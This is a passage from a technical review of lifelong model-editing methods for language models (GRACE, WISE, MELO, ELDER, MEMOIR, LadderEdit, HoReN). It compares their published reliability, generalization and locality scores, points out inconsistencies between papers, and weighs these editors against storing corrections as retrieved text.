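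Both faults look partly fixable. A deployed assistant usually wraps every question in the same template, so an operator could store each edit with the wrapped question instead of the question alone. Training each correction to end with a stop marker might also prevent the rambling. Yang and colleagues name reliable stopping as a goal for future editors. Some newer work has already changed its tests. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free decoding a core measure and warns that many editors do well under teacher forcing but much worse without it.

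GRACE's low score in *The Mirage of Model Editing* probably comes from a fault in its implementation or settings rather than from forgetting. After 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, its reliability was 0.26 even with teacher forcing, compared with 0.99 or 1.00 in the HoReN and LadderEdit papers. A repeated question lies at distance zero from its own key, so GRACE should retrieve nearly all of these edits. Instead, it performed as if its codebook were empty. On all three models and on both zsRE and QAEdit, its reliability after 1,000 edits was within 0.02 of its score on rephrasings after a single edit, most of which it failed to match to the stored edit.

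### Reruns of WISE, MELO, ELDER and MEMOIR

The next table follows four other methods through tests with 1,000 zsRE edits:

| Method | Tested in the paper on | Model | Reliability | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | WISE | LLaMA2-7B | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| WISE | MEMOIR | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| WISE | HoReN | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| WISE | LadderEdit | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.66 | 0.64 |
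| MELO | ELDER | LLaMA2-7B | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| MELO | LadderEdit | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| ELDER | ELDER | LLaMA2-7B | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ELDER | LadderEdit | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| MEMOIR | MEMOIR | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| MEMOIR | LadderEdit | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The published results agree most closely for WISE. Under the usual editing test, Yang and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.76 and a generalization of 0.71 on the chat version of LLaMA2-7B, almost the same as the WISE paper reported. On Llama-3-8B they measured 0.51 and 0.48. WISE evidently works less well on LLaMA-3, as several teams have found.

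Two teams report a reliability of about 0.65 for MELO with large models, far below the 0.98 that its developers reported for T5. Neither result shows how well MELO could do with a carefully chosen radius, but because the two agree, the gap is unlikely to be the result of one careless rerun.

The WISE results in the LadderEdit paper match those in the MEMOIR paper to two decimals, in this table and on Mistral-7B, where both papers report 0.70 and 0.67. Either one team reused the other's figures or both ran the same code on the same edits. The second paper adds no independent evidence in either case.

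The SoLA paper gives the same results as the MELO paper for MELO and the unedited models on the three original streams, but with the labels for edited and unrelated data swapped. It therefore lists the unedited T5 as scoring 0.72 on the questions chosen for editing and 0.31 on ordinary ones, the reverse of what the GRACE and MELO papers report. SoLA's own row must be mislabeled too. Its scores for the question stream are 0.73 and 0.99, and the 0.99 can only be for the edits, because storing corrections cannot raise accuracy on ordinary questions from 0.72 to 0.99.

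### Why ELDER's results differ so much

ELDER's reliability is 0.94 in its own paper but 0.61 in the LadderEdit paper. Partial credit can't explain the gap. The ELDER paper counts only exact matches as correct, and its unedited models score below 1%, so any partial credit in the LadderEdit paper should make the score there higher.

The base model may account for some of the loss, since WISE's reliability was 0.24 lower on Llama-3-8B than on LLaMA2 when Yang and colleagues tested both. The training data may account for more of it. ELDER's developers trained on four edits at a time, possibly with several wordings of the same question. A stream of single edits with one wording each would give the router fewer examples, and each update could pull the shared adapters towards a single answer.

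A third source, the SoLA paper by Luo and colleagues, reports that ELDER scores 0.97 on edited questions with T5 and 0.86 on edited court documents with BERT. These results favour the ELDER paper's own account, but they come from much smaller models and a question stream with many rephrasings. Running ELDER on LLaMA-3 with batches of one and of four would be a simple test of whether batching causes the disagreement.

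The error bars in the LadderEdit paper don't show how stable its results were across reruns, because the same values repeat in a way that measured values almost never would. For ELDER on LLaMA-3, the paper gives standard deviations of 0.014, 0.017, 0.019 and 0.021 for reliability at 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 zsRE edits. The same four numbers appear for ELDER on CounterFact and for WISE on both datasets.

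The LadderEdit paper reports lower scores for MEMOIR than MEMOIR's own paper does, and the difference affects LadderEdit's main comparison. In the LadderEdit paper, the average of reliability, generalization and locality after 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3 is 0.95 for LadderEdit and 0.76 for MEMOIR. The scores in MEMOIR's own paper average 0.93. LadderEdit's average drops to 0.92 when it has to find its adapters with the Contriever retriever. On these figures the two methods are nearly equal, and MEMOIR needs about a sixteenth of the storage.

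A poorly set matching threshold could explain why MEMOIR's locality is 0.80 in the rerun and 1.00 in the original. It would not easily explain the rerun's lower reliability, because removing the matching step did not change reliability in MEMOIR's own tests. Something else must have differed, such as the training steps or the masks.

### Losses at 2,000 and 50,000 edits

The LadderEdit paper is the only one that tests all of these methods up to 50,000 edits. The table compares 2,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B with 50,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Qwen2.5-7B. The results in LadderEdit's row assume that the correct adapter for each question is already known.

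| Method | 2,000 edits: reliability | 2,000: generalization | 2,000: locality | 50,000 edits: reliability | 50,000: generalization | 50,000: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| MELO | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| ELDER | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| WISE | 0.55 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
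| LadderEdit | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRACE's losses are again missed retrievals, since only its generalization is low.

MELO seems to lose edits through semantic drift or deleted keys. Its reported storage equals that of one uncompressed rank-8 adapter per edit, so later edits can't have overwritten earlier ones. After 2,000 edits, adapters of the same size had a reliability of 0.94 when the test supplied the right adapter, compared with 0.55 for MELO. If the adapters were equally well trained, the difference comes from MELO's search. Drift may not be the only cause, because Luo and colleagues' experiment with larger clusters didn't separate the effects of moving centres from those of deletions.

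Overwriting best explains the fall in WISE's scores. Reliability and generalization fall together, as they would if later edits had damaged the stored answers, while locality stays at 1.00, so the router still keeps unrelated questions out of the side memory. ELDER's reliability and generalization also fall together, from 0.78 and 0.72 after 100 edits to 0.49 and 0.44 after 2,000. Overwriting is likely here too because ELDER's edits share adapters. But each edit also retrains the router, so an old question may get the wrong mixture of adapters. Saving each question's mixture at the time of its edit, and reusing it in testing, would separate the two causes.

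MEMOIR's locality also falls, so it seems to suffer from both overwriting and false matches. At 50,000 edits its generalization is slightly higher than its reliability, which is odd for any memory that stores the original wording. LadderEdit shows the same pattern, with a larger gap.

The two halves of the table use different datasets, so they don't form a single trend. On Qwen2.5-7B, WISE had a reliability of 0.46 after 2,000 zsRE edits but 0.59 after 10,000 WikiBigEdit edits, and ELDER and MELO show similar rises. WikiBigEdit uses real facts from Wikidata, some of which the model may partly know already, so losing an edit there can reduce reliability less.

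The two newest papers also disagree about whether zsRE or WikiBigEdit edits disturb unrelated answers more. In Fang and colleagues' HoReN paper, AlphaEdit's locality on LLaMA-3.1-8B after 1,000 edits is 0.74 on zsRE but only 0.19 on WikiBigEdit. In Yu and colleagues' LadderEdit paper, its locality on Qwen2.5-7B is 0.18 after 2,000 zsRE edits and 0.74 after 10,000 WikiBigEdit edits. The disagreement may come from the locality questions, which share a subject with the edits in the HoReN paper but are described as coming from unrelated subjects in the LadderEdit paper. If so, LadderEdit's locality of 0.98 on WikiBigEdit and HoReN's 0.65 measure different things and can't be used to rank the methods.

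### Storing the corrections as text

These comparisons all omit the simpler method of storing the correction as text and putting it in the prompt. In Thede and colleagues' WikiBigEdit tests, this method beat every editor, with 79% of rephrased questions answered correctly. Continued fine-tuning with LoRA adapters also held up better than the specialized editors.

Yang and colleagues found something similar for fine-tuning. After 1,000 QAEdit edits under realistic conditions, fine-tuning a single layer still corrected 41% of the errors on average, compared with 9% for the other editors. But it badly damaged unrelated answers, with locality between 0.00 and 0.20 depending on the model. GRACE scored 1.00 on locality in the same test but corrected only about 2% of the errors, so neither method would be much use to an operator.

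Text also takes little space. The facts about one film in Pulici and colleagues' study take about 2.2 kilobytes, including a retrieval vector of 1,024 numbers, compared with 37 kilobytes for an entry in HoReN and 1.9 megabytes for one in LadderEdit. A person can read, correct or delete a text entry, and storing it requires no training. The model can also reason from a correction in its prompt, so a new fact may improve answers to related questions that a stored vector would leave unchanged.

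The main drawback of adding retrieved facts to the prompt is that answering can take up to twice as long. If a question has 20 tokens and each of two retrieved facts has 25, the model has to process 70 tokens before it can answer, which takes three and a half times as much computation as the question alone. An efficient implementation of HoReN's search would add only about 1%. For a service that answers millions of questions and needs to correct only a few, a quick check with a small adapter could be worth the extra storage. A text system could also avoid much of the extra computation by adding facts only when one is close enough to the question.

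Editors have also improved since that comparison. On WikiBigEdit, HoReN scores 0.75 on generalization, and LadderEdit scores 0.84 when given the right adapter. Both scores are near the 79% for stored text, but the models, the number of edits and the scoring all differ.

Some of the advantage of text may come from using a trained retriever, which an editor can also use. After 1,000 zsRE edits, LadderEdit's generalization was 0.86 when it used Contriever to select the adapter, while MELO's was 0.59 with its own clustered index. Some applications also have no prompt to add text to. For example, the BERT model that sorts court documents can't follow a written instruction to classify similar cases differently.

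None of the experiments described here uses the same retriever to compare inserting text with loading an adapter. Such a test would need free decoding, natural stopping and questions about neighbouring facts, and it should measure the time per answer. It would show whether training an adapter for each edit has any advantage over storing the sentence used to train it.
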